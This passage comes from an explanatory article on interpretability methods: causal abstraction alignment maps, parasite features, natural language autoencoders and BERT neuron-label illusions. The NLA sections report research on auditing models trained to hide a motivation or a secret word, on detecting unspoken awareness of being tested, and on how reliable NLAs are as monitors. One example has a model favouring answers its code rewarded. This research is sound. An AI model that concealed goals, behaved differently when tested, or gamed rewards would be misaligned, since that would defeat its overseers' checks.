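| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

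The table seems to show which algorithm the network uses and where. The network compares the pairs in layer 1 and doesn't keep a separate record of the first object. Alignments that used whole neurons instead of rotated coordinates scored at most 0.73 on the first algorithm in layer 1, so the rotation mattered. The scores are the best of three attempts, though, and Geiger and colleagues measured them on the same data they used to learn the rotations.

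Even a perfect score does not settle what a block stores. The researchers trained a second rotation to find the identity of the first object inside the block for "first pair equal". It scored 0.51, so they concluded that the block holds the relation and not the objects. They got the opposite result with BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT perfectly matched an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the corresponding block split almost perfectly (with an IIA of up to 0.98) into one part for each word, so it stored the two words rather than the entailment relation between them.

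As a check, Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights, which do no better than chance on the task. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA above chance, but IIA rose when the layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. They took the check as evidence that their method can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. It also shows that a larger space of possible alignments can yield higher scores even when the network has learned nothing.

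### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. It only has to be invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow every invertible map, and proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

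- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and digital images.
- The network must be *input-injective*, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- It must be *output-surjective*, meaning that at every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network must have enough layers and entries to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one entry to spare in each layer that it uses.
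- The network must solve the task.

We can illustrate the idea of the proof with the four reviews from the previous section, "bad", "good", "not bad" and "not good". Suppose a network classifies them correctly and stores each as a different activation. We propose an algorithm that first checks whether the review begins with "b". If so, it answers "negative". If not, it answers "positive" unless the review is "not good". This gives the right answer for all four reviews, but nobody would expect a network to work this way.

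We number the reviews 1 to 4 in the order above. We choose an alignment map that sends the activation for review 1 to (1, 1), the activation for review 2 to (2, 2), and so on, so that either coordinate identifies the review. We match the first coordinate to "begins with b" and leave the second unmatched. The readout is a lookup table that returns yes for 1 and no for 2, 3 and 4.

Next, we take "good" as the base and "bad" as the source, and swap the first coordinate. This gives (1, 2), which no review produces. According to the algorithm, the review now begins with "b", so the output should be "negative". We have not yet assigned an activation to (1, 2), so we pick an unused one for which the network outputs "negative". We do the same for all 12 mixed pairs, each time picking an activation that gives the output the algorithm requires. As long as we never use an activation twice, the map is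 invertible. IIA is now 100%, and we could have done the same with any other algorithm that classifies the four reviews correctly.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer for infinitely many inputs. There are always enough activations, because the states that inputs and swaps can produce can be listed, whereas the activations that lead to any given answer are too numerous to list. The first step relies on input-injectivity, since each coordinate can identify the input only if the layer does. The second relies on output-surjectivity, which supplies an activation for each required answer. Everything specific to the algorithm is in the map. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as a form of extreme overfitting, because building the map requires perfect information about both the network and its activations.

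Input-injectivity hinders interpretation here. A layer that still determines the whole input also determines every variable computable from the input, including "begins with b".

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers are almost surely input-injective at initialization if their weights and activations are exact real numbers rather than rounded ones. The proof covers all the activations in a layer together, and they conjecture that the activation at a single token position has the same property. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also cites Nikolaou and colleagues (2025) in support of injectivity in transformers. Other kinds of networks can map different inputs to the same activations, but Sutter and colleagues observed no such collisions in the small ones they tested. Output-surjectivity is less certain in theory, because a language model's last layer may be unable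 to rank some tokens first, but earlier work suggests that models can still produce all their tokens in practice.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. So Sutter, Minder and colleagues reran the hierarchical equality experiment with three kinds of alignment map: one that left the coordinates unchanged, a rotation like those DAS uses, and a *reversible residual network*, which is a neural network whose input can be computed exactly from its output. They measured IIA on held-out examples.

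With rotations, the match with the pairwise algorithm again got much worse in the deeper layers. With the reversible network, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier results had seemed to locate the comparison of pairs in layer 1, but only because the map was limited to rotations. The match with a different algorithm, "which object comes first", stayed near 50% even with the reversible network. Further experiments suggested that the network being interpreted contained the information, but the map was too small to use it.

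In networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80%. These networks do not solve the task, so the theorem does not apply to them. As the networks were trained, simpler maps gradually caught up.

A more realistic test used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Other researchers had already proposed a circuit for this task in another model. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, where the third letter is the giver and the fourth is the recipient the model must predict.

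Of the models Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size, and alignments with randomly initialized models reached 100% IIA. For the two smallest models, alignment was worse after training than before. The researchers suggest that training may have compressed these models' activations into fewer directions, which would make the information harder for the map to access.

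They also tested the largest model at different points in training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start. One- and two-layer versions did so later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

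So 100% IIA with a flexible map is very weak evidence that a network has learned an algorithm. It shows that the activations carry enough information for the map to work with, but a random network's activations can also carry enough.

### What might restrict the map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is vacuous without some assumption about how networks store information. Researchers who have reason to think that the features they care about lie along straight directions (the *linear representation hypothesis*) can restrict themselves to linear maps. Otherwise they face what the paper calls the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A flexible map may find variables that a rotation would miss, but there is no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

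The dilemma arises in practice. Other researchers have found that language models place days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, although some would count these as linear features with more than one dimension. In the Pythia experiment, rotations followed the model's performance, which might incline us towards the linear hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues also find this suggestive, but admit that they can't turn it into a formal argument. They also note that rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can partly learn the task too.

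Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, which are small models trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the concept on its own instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included testing whether a probe could memorize arbitrary labels, and reporting both its accuracy and its complexity. No remedy settled the argument, but these two are easy to adopt for alignment maps, and one group has already used the memorization test with causal abstraction. At a minimum, researchers who report a high IIA should also report the IIA that the same kind of map achieves on an untrained network.

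Philosophers know a version of the problem as the *triviality argument*. An early account of computation held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in a way that respects how each changes. Critics replied that this condition is far too easy to meet if any mapping is allowed. In a 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues ask which mappings should be allowed. They warn that looser constraints may lead us to attribute too many representations to a system, and they argue that the most productive way to explore the issue is through generalization and prediction.

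A test by Sutter, Minder and colleagues shows why generalization helps. They trained an alignment map for the task with two names using one set of names, then tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and IIA was low. A map that had captured the order of the names should have worked with any names, so this one had probably learned something about the particular names in its training set.

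But it matters how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. The maps that matched random networks also did well on held-out examples, so an ordinary split into training and test data didn't expose them; the test examples also had to use new names. An alignment map's domain of validity should therefore specify what varied between training and testing, and a researcher who claims to have found a general variable should vary everything that the variable is supposed to ignore.

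### Several algorithms for one network

A good match is less informative when other matches are possible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. This *non-uniqueness* is a separate problem from overly flexible maps, because several interpretations may remain even after we agree on which maps to allow.

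Sometimes the interpretations are compatible. In a version of the hierarchical equality network with 32 entries per layer, the algorithm that compares both pairs and the algorithm that compares only the first pair both had an IIA of 0.99 in layer 1. They don't conflict because the second algorithm is the first with one variable left out.

The two interpretations of the review network, by contrast, make different predictions about the same swap. One is that the network checks whether the review begins with "b", and the other might be that it checks for the word "not". With "bad" as the source and "good" as the base, the first predicts "negative" and the second predicts "positive", since neither review contains "not". The flexible map let us satisfy either prediction by assigning a different activation to the swapped state. To choose between the interpretations, we would have to fix the map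 before looking at the answer, or test it on reviews not used to build it.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions rules out the lookup table, but it doesn't guarantee a faithful interpretation. *Parasite Features* describes adding one entry to a layer of an ordinary English language model. The entry records the gender of the subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect which verb comes next, and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

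Suppose that this entry, g, is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. Another entry, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives (g, n) = (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1). As in the first section, we change coordinates to the sum g + n and the difference g − n. This is a rotation by 45 degrees, apart from a reflection and a change of scale. The man's sum is −4 and his difference is −2, while the woman's sum is 2. If we replace the man's sum with the woman's and keep his difference, we get (g, n) = (0, 2). Now n is positive, so the model outputs "are".

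So swapping between two singular subjects has made the verb plural, as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs. The swapped coordinate reads gender from one entry and writes to another that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. The unedited model's outputs would expose the false rule here, since it outputs "is" after "The woman next to the counter", but they would not on a dataset where the men always appear alone and the women in groups.

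The trick depends on the sizes of the numbers. If g were −1 or 1, the same swap would give (0, 0), which wouldn't determine the verb. A general linear map can compensate by stretching one direction relative to another, which a pure rotation can't do. In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They report that DAS found parasite features in existing language models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful feature must match the algorithm under intervention, but that matching is not sufficient evidence of faithfulness.

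This continues an earlier dispute about edits that write to directions the network does not normally use. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that swapping part of an activation can create an "interpretability illusion", in which the edit changes the output through a parallel pathway rather than through the feature it is supposed to control. A simple example is an activation with three entries. The first is −3 for a singular subject and 3 for a plural one, but does not affect the output. The second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the third is 0 on every real input. The model outputs "are" if the second and third entries add up to more than zero, so the second normally controls the verb, but a nonzero third entry would also affect it.

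A singular subject gives (−3, −1, 0) and a plural one gives (3, 1, 0). If we replace the sum of the singular activation's first and third entries with the plural's sum, keeping their difference and the second entry fixed, the activation becomes (0, −1, 3). The last two entries now total 2, so the model outputs "are", as it should if we had found where it stores number. But the second entry, which normally controls the verb, hasn't changed. The edit worked through the third entry, which is always 0 on real inputs. In a parasite feature, by contrast, the edit works through a direction that the model uses, and connects it to an unrelated concept.

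Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an edit that uses such directions, and that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method. They also argued that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines a cause. I think they are right if the aim is to control the model, since the edit does make it say "are". But the edit is weak evidence about how the unedited model chooses its verbs, because the third entry never contributes anything on real inputs.

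## Describing activations in text and rebuilding them from the text

In the experiments above, researchers used an inverse to write changes back into a network, then judged the interpretation by the network's output. *Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) instead test an interpretation by how well it can be reversed. One language model describes an activation in English, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement by Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

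### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder (NLA) from two modified copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the *activation verbalizer*, turns an activation into text. The researchers give it a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages, sampling its words from the probabilities it computes, so the same activation can get different descriptions.

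The *activation reconstructor* is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear step (plus a constant) converts its final state into a guess at the original activation. If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimize the average squared error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

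where E is the average over activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose the activations are (3, 1), (5, −1), (−2, 0) and (−6, 0), and the verbalizer writes "positive" for the first two and "negative" for the others. The average activation is (0, 0), and always guessing it gives an average squared error of 19. The best reconstructions are (4, 0) for "positive" and (−4, 0) for "negative", which give an average squared error of 3. The FVE is therefore 1 − 3/19, about 0.84. Swapping the two words would make every description false, but the FVE would still be 0.84 once the reconstructor had learned the swap, as with the labels "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" in the first section.

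An NLA can't have a strict inverse, because activations vary continuously and there are only finitely many descriptions of under 500 tokens. The researchers also scale every activation to length one before comparing it with its reconstruction, so even a reconstruction with an FVE of 1 would recover only the activation's direction.

Training has two stages. The first is a *warm start*, which is needed because an unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token. The researchers give Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text that break off partway, and ask it which features a language model would be "thinking about" to predict what comes next. Claude never receives the activations, so its summaries of these features are guesses based on the text. The researchers then train the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor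 to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild it from the description, and training makes descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated.

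Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty on large changes to the verbalizer's word probabilities together prevent this, but neither requires the text to be true.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry information

The descriptions are still informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then rebuilt an activation from each version, subtracted one from the other, and added a scaled copy of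 the difference to the model's activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, which is closer to a true reversal. This did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located rhyme planning. Adding a difference is less demanding than replacing the whole activation, because any error that the two reconstructions share cancels out. So the partial success with "mouse" shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a useful change in the activation, but not that it can supply a working substitute for the original.

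In another experiment, the prompt asked for an odd number but included code that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and adding the resulting difference in activations made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This edit did not name the answer, whereas the rhyme edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse". Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like an extra instruction in the prompt. On that reading, the state affects the choice but might not be a belief about rewards. The behaviour was also brittle and did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

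The NLA was more useful in a case where nobody knew the answer beforehand. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

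Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on five tasks in which they knew what information to expect in an activation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification task. They acknowledge that a language model would probably do well on all five tasks by reading the original text. The tasks are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything beyond what is in the text.

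*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to twelve models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The NLAs were trained on the original models, before this fine-tuning, yet their descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Models with different secret words got different descriptions for the same text, which could not happen if the verbalizer were only guessing the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovers the concealed word for most of its models.

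*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that descriptions can also help a model use its own latent knowledge. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself.

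NLAs have also helped with auditing models. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motivation, and an automated investigator uncovered it 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA. Without one, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of learned directions.

### False details

The same descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking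 any conclusion by another method.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect it to fall, since false claims take up space that could help the reconstructor. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, but the differences were noisy.

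Šekrst and Geld think the deletion test measures how close a claim comes to the right region of activation space, not whether it is true. A false claim that names the wrong Korean king is more useful for reconstruction than a false claim about football, but the two would be equally useless if truth were what mattered. This suggests that any wording that points to the right region helps, and true claims about the text tend to be the closest. They add that the researchers deleted only claims about the text, so the test provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's own reasoning.

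### Training an autoencoder on false descriptions

In 2026, another group of researchers tested the effect of using bad descriptions in the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, and changed only Claude's instructions for writing the summaries.

Their mildest change added the same sentence to every summary, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat it during the warm start, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. They then had Claude write a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves. After 100 iterations, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did. A constant sentence gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to rebuild, and descriptions have a length limit, so training favours replacing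 it with text that varies.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Claude to make false statements related to the text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. They then trained one NLA on false summaries and another on ordinary ones. To compare the two NLAs, they collected descriptions of 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored every claim it could check against the text, with partial credit. The researchers call a claim that fits the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows what the model was computing.

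| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its claims slightly more truthful, but not nearly enough to explain why its FVE doubled. In the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds while the FVE rose. The ordinary NLA's result matters more in practice because that NLA followed the standard recipe.

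### Why false descriptions can still work

The researchers suggest two explanations, which could both be true. One is that rebuilding the activations depends mostly on a few correct words. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when it invented everything else. Its false description of the textile advertisement, for example, correctly gave the last word as "wheat". Both finished NLAs also correctly quoted the end of a text about exercise that broke off at "exer", though one described the text as marketing for rehabilitation and the other as being about a book.

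Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, ruins the reconstruction, whereas deleting the other two hardly affects it. The researchers also trained an NLA on final paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, in earlier work on a different model, a reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text scored 0.64. An activation helps the model predict the next token, so it's not surprising that the latest tokens determine much of it.

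The other explanation is that false claims can act as a code, as long as they vary with the text in a regular way. If the verbalizer always describes recipes as shipping news, the reconstructor can learn to treat "shipping news" as a sign of a recipe. The researchers compare this to *subliminal learning*, in which a language model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers the other model generated.

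A forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, provides some evidence for a code. The post describes an NLA trained on a larger model, Qwen 3.6-27B. The source text did not support about 90% of the specific claims in the NLA's descriptions. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind, such as "Redmond" with "Austin", lowered the FVE by 0.219. Rewriting the general topics and style while keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. So the reconstructor relied most on the kind of detail that was usually false. However, the specifics included quotations, so some of the effect may have come from correctly quoted final tokens.

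Any such code probably doesn't depend on exact wording, because the FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the Claude descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. But a false claim can survive translation. If a description names the wrong Korean king, so does its French version, and the reconstructor can still infer that the text is about Korean history. A person who reads for themes can infer that too, but one who believes the detail will be misled. Running the same tests on the NLA trained on false summaries would show whether its code also depends on meaning or on particular phrases.

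The false-summary experiment was limited to one small, fairly old model and 20,000 training documents, whereas Anthropic had used 100,000 for the same model. Anthropic's version reached an FVE of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the experiment's ordinary NLA. Anthropic's much larger NLA for Opus 4.6 was also far more accurate. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. These rates came from a different judge and different texts, so they are not strictly comparable with 7.6%, but the gap is large enough that we should not assume fewer than a tenth of the claims made by a frontier model's NLA are true.

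The Opus 4.6 NLA had an FVE of 0.61, lower than either of the Qwen NLAs, even though its descriptions were much more accurate, so the comparison still does not support using FVE as a measure of truth.

### Rewarding true claims

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, one fix is to reward it separately. *Fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* adds a reward for the share of names and numbers in a description that appear in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, that share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while reconstruction barely changed, with FVE going from 0.413 to 0.419. However, the reward counts only exact matches, so the verbalizer can earn it by copying names from the text.

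*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a language model as the judge instead, rewarding claims that fit the text or its likely continuations and penalizing claims that don't. Fifty iterations of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that they became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When the researchers penalized false claims throughout training, false claims also became rarer, but mostly because the descriptions became vague. For example, an announcement from a Korean language program was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

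Both fixes apply only to claims that can be checked against the text. In the second, the judge is instructed to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state. Auditors most want to trust these claims, but neither fix trains the verbalizer to get them right.

More training on reconstruction may not help with them either. In the same paper, all the evaluations improved during the first 100 iterations, but some then got worse as reconstruction kept improving. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a method the model could plausibly have used to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that training replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the activation.

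### What a successful reconstruction certifies

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes *identification*, where a reader can tell which activation a description is about, from *discrimination*, where a reader can tell a true description of that activation from a false one. Training requires only identification, because the error measures how far a reconstruction is from the original activation and involves no comparison between competing descriptions.

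To measure both, Denamganaï used the reconstructor from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to compare pairs of descriptions of an activation. The description whose reconstruction was closer in direction to the activation won. This is a generous test, since a human reader never has the true activation for comparison. The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions from other conversations, but it won only 60.2% of the time against a copy of itself with one claim changed (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes chance).

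In one case, changing "trademark" to "copyright" made a claim about the user's question false. Edits like this increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 0.06 degrees, on top of an existing error of about 22 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so by this measure, rewording a description harmed it more than making one of its claims false.

The 60.2% figure needs some caution because it comes from 35 conversations and Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original description is true. These descriptions are often wrong, so some of the comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no right answer for the judge to choose. This problem affects the measurements in degrees less, because they show that the score hardly changes when a single claim is changed, whichever version is true.

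A high FVE therefore shows only that one particular reconstructor can approximate the activations from the descriptions on data like the evaluation set. It doesn't show that any individual claim in the descriptions is true. A low FVE means that the descriptions leave out much of what distinguishes one activation from another, or that the reconstructor can't use that information.

Šekrst and Geld propose dividing each description into the part that identifies a state and the part that describes what the state does. In their example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. Reconstruction can support the first part, but the second needs a separate test. They suggest editing the second part and rebuilding the activation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score never supported that claim.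 If it does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

This test is harder to apply to claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, even when it didn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested. They tended to mention it less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way. The best evidence would come from cases where the belief is present without its usual signs, or the signs without the belief. The original study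 contains two such cases among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. The NLA-based measure flagged both as showing awareness of being tested, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

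## A BERT neuron that meant different things on different datasets

Natural language autoencoders describe a whole activation for one input, while an older method, still in use, describes a single neuron across many inputs. Researchers run a dataset through the network, collect the inputs that activate the neuron most, and look for what they have in common. If the top ten sentences all mention cancer, they label the neuron "cancer". In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that such a label can be convincing on one dataset and wrong on another.

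### Reading a neuron from its top sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave the standard version of BERT, a language model from 2018, 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final-layer activation at a marker that BERT places at the start of every input. This activation is a list of 768 numbers that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence. To interpret neuron 221, they sorted the sentences in one dataset by the 221st number and read the ones at the top.

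On Quora, the top sentences were questions about what songs mean, such as "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?" In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have reached a clear interpretation, but it would have depended on which dataset they chose.

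To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences, with each set drawn from a single dataset. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the sentences furthest along a random direction, which mixes all 768 entries, and the rest contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not how the researchers had picked the sentences.

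| How the ten sentences were picked | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

So the top sentences do resemble one another. But random directions did as well as neurons, which means finding a pattern is no evidence that the network stores the concept in that particular neuron.

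The patterns also changed with the data. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning should have one. The figure is rough because they decided by hand which descriptions meant the same thing, and because their results cover 25 neuron sets across the four datasets, which suggests that annotators judged at most six neurons on all four.

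### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might store a concept. We can picture the activations as points on a flat map, with Quora questions in the west and Wikipedia sentences in the east. Maths is a *global* concept, with north as its direction, if sentences about maths become more common as we go north from any starting point. Songs are a *dataset-level* concept if going north leads to more sentences about songs in the west but not in the east. Maths is a *local* concept if the sentences about it sit together in one spot, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

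To look for such directions, they used words as a stand-in for concepts. They took 915 tokens that were common in all four datasets, sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four datasets, and 1.6% showed the same trend, rising or falling, in all four.

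Most trends in one dataset therefore don't hold in all four. Global directions do seem to exist, though. Given the single-dataset rates, only about 0.06% of pairs would agree in direction across all four datasets if the trends were unrelated. The tokens with the most trends were the quotation mark and words like "can", "is" and "are", so some of these directions may track grammar or style rather than a topic.

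The researchers suggest three causes for the illusion. One is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their top sentences come from different regions too. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activation alone. The top sentences may also differ in how strongly they activate the neuron. For any two datasets, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped only 38% of the time.

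Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of a direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. This would explain why random directions looked meaningful. To test this, the researchers compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. The two matched better when annotators had found a pattern, but the overlap was small in both cases (0.026 with a pattern and 0.010 without, where 1 is a perfect match).

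The last cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

A few odd sentences do not seem to cause the illusion, since it persisted when the researchers removed the 10% furthest from the rest. Such sentences did take up many top-ten places, though. On Quora, the most distant 1% of questions accounted for 48% of them, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

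### Precision and recall of a neuron label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) agree that interpretations need checking on several datasets, but they think there is another reason for the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at inputs that strongly activated the neuron. This tests whether those inputs fit the label, but not whether other inputs that fit the label also activate the neuron.

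If we count a neuron as active when its activation is above some threshold, we can measure both:

recall = (inputs that are active and fit the label) / (inputs that are active)

precision = (inputs that are active and fit the label) / (inputs that fit the label)

These definitions treat the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as a prediction of it. Some papers do the reverse, which swaps the two names, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

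Recall tests the interpretation map's step from the neuron to the concept. When recall is high, we can infer the concept from an active neuron. Precision tests the step back, and when it is high, we can infer from the concept's presence that the neuron is active, though not its exact activation.

In an example with invented counts, a neuron is active on 10 of 1,000 Quora questions, the only 10 that ask what a song means. Two of them are about Johnny Cash. Another 90 questions mention songs in some other way. On 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, the neuron is active on 10 that begin with a date and inactive on all 40 about songs.

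| Label | Recall on Quora | Precision on Quora | Recall on both | Precision on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "about a song" | 10/10 = 100% | 10/100 = 10% | 10/20 = 50% | 10/140 = 7% |
| "asks what a song means" | 10/10 = 100% | 10/10 = 100% | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% |
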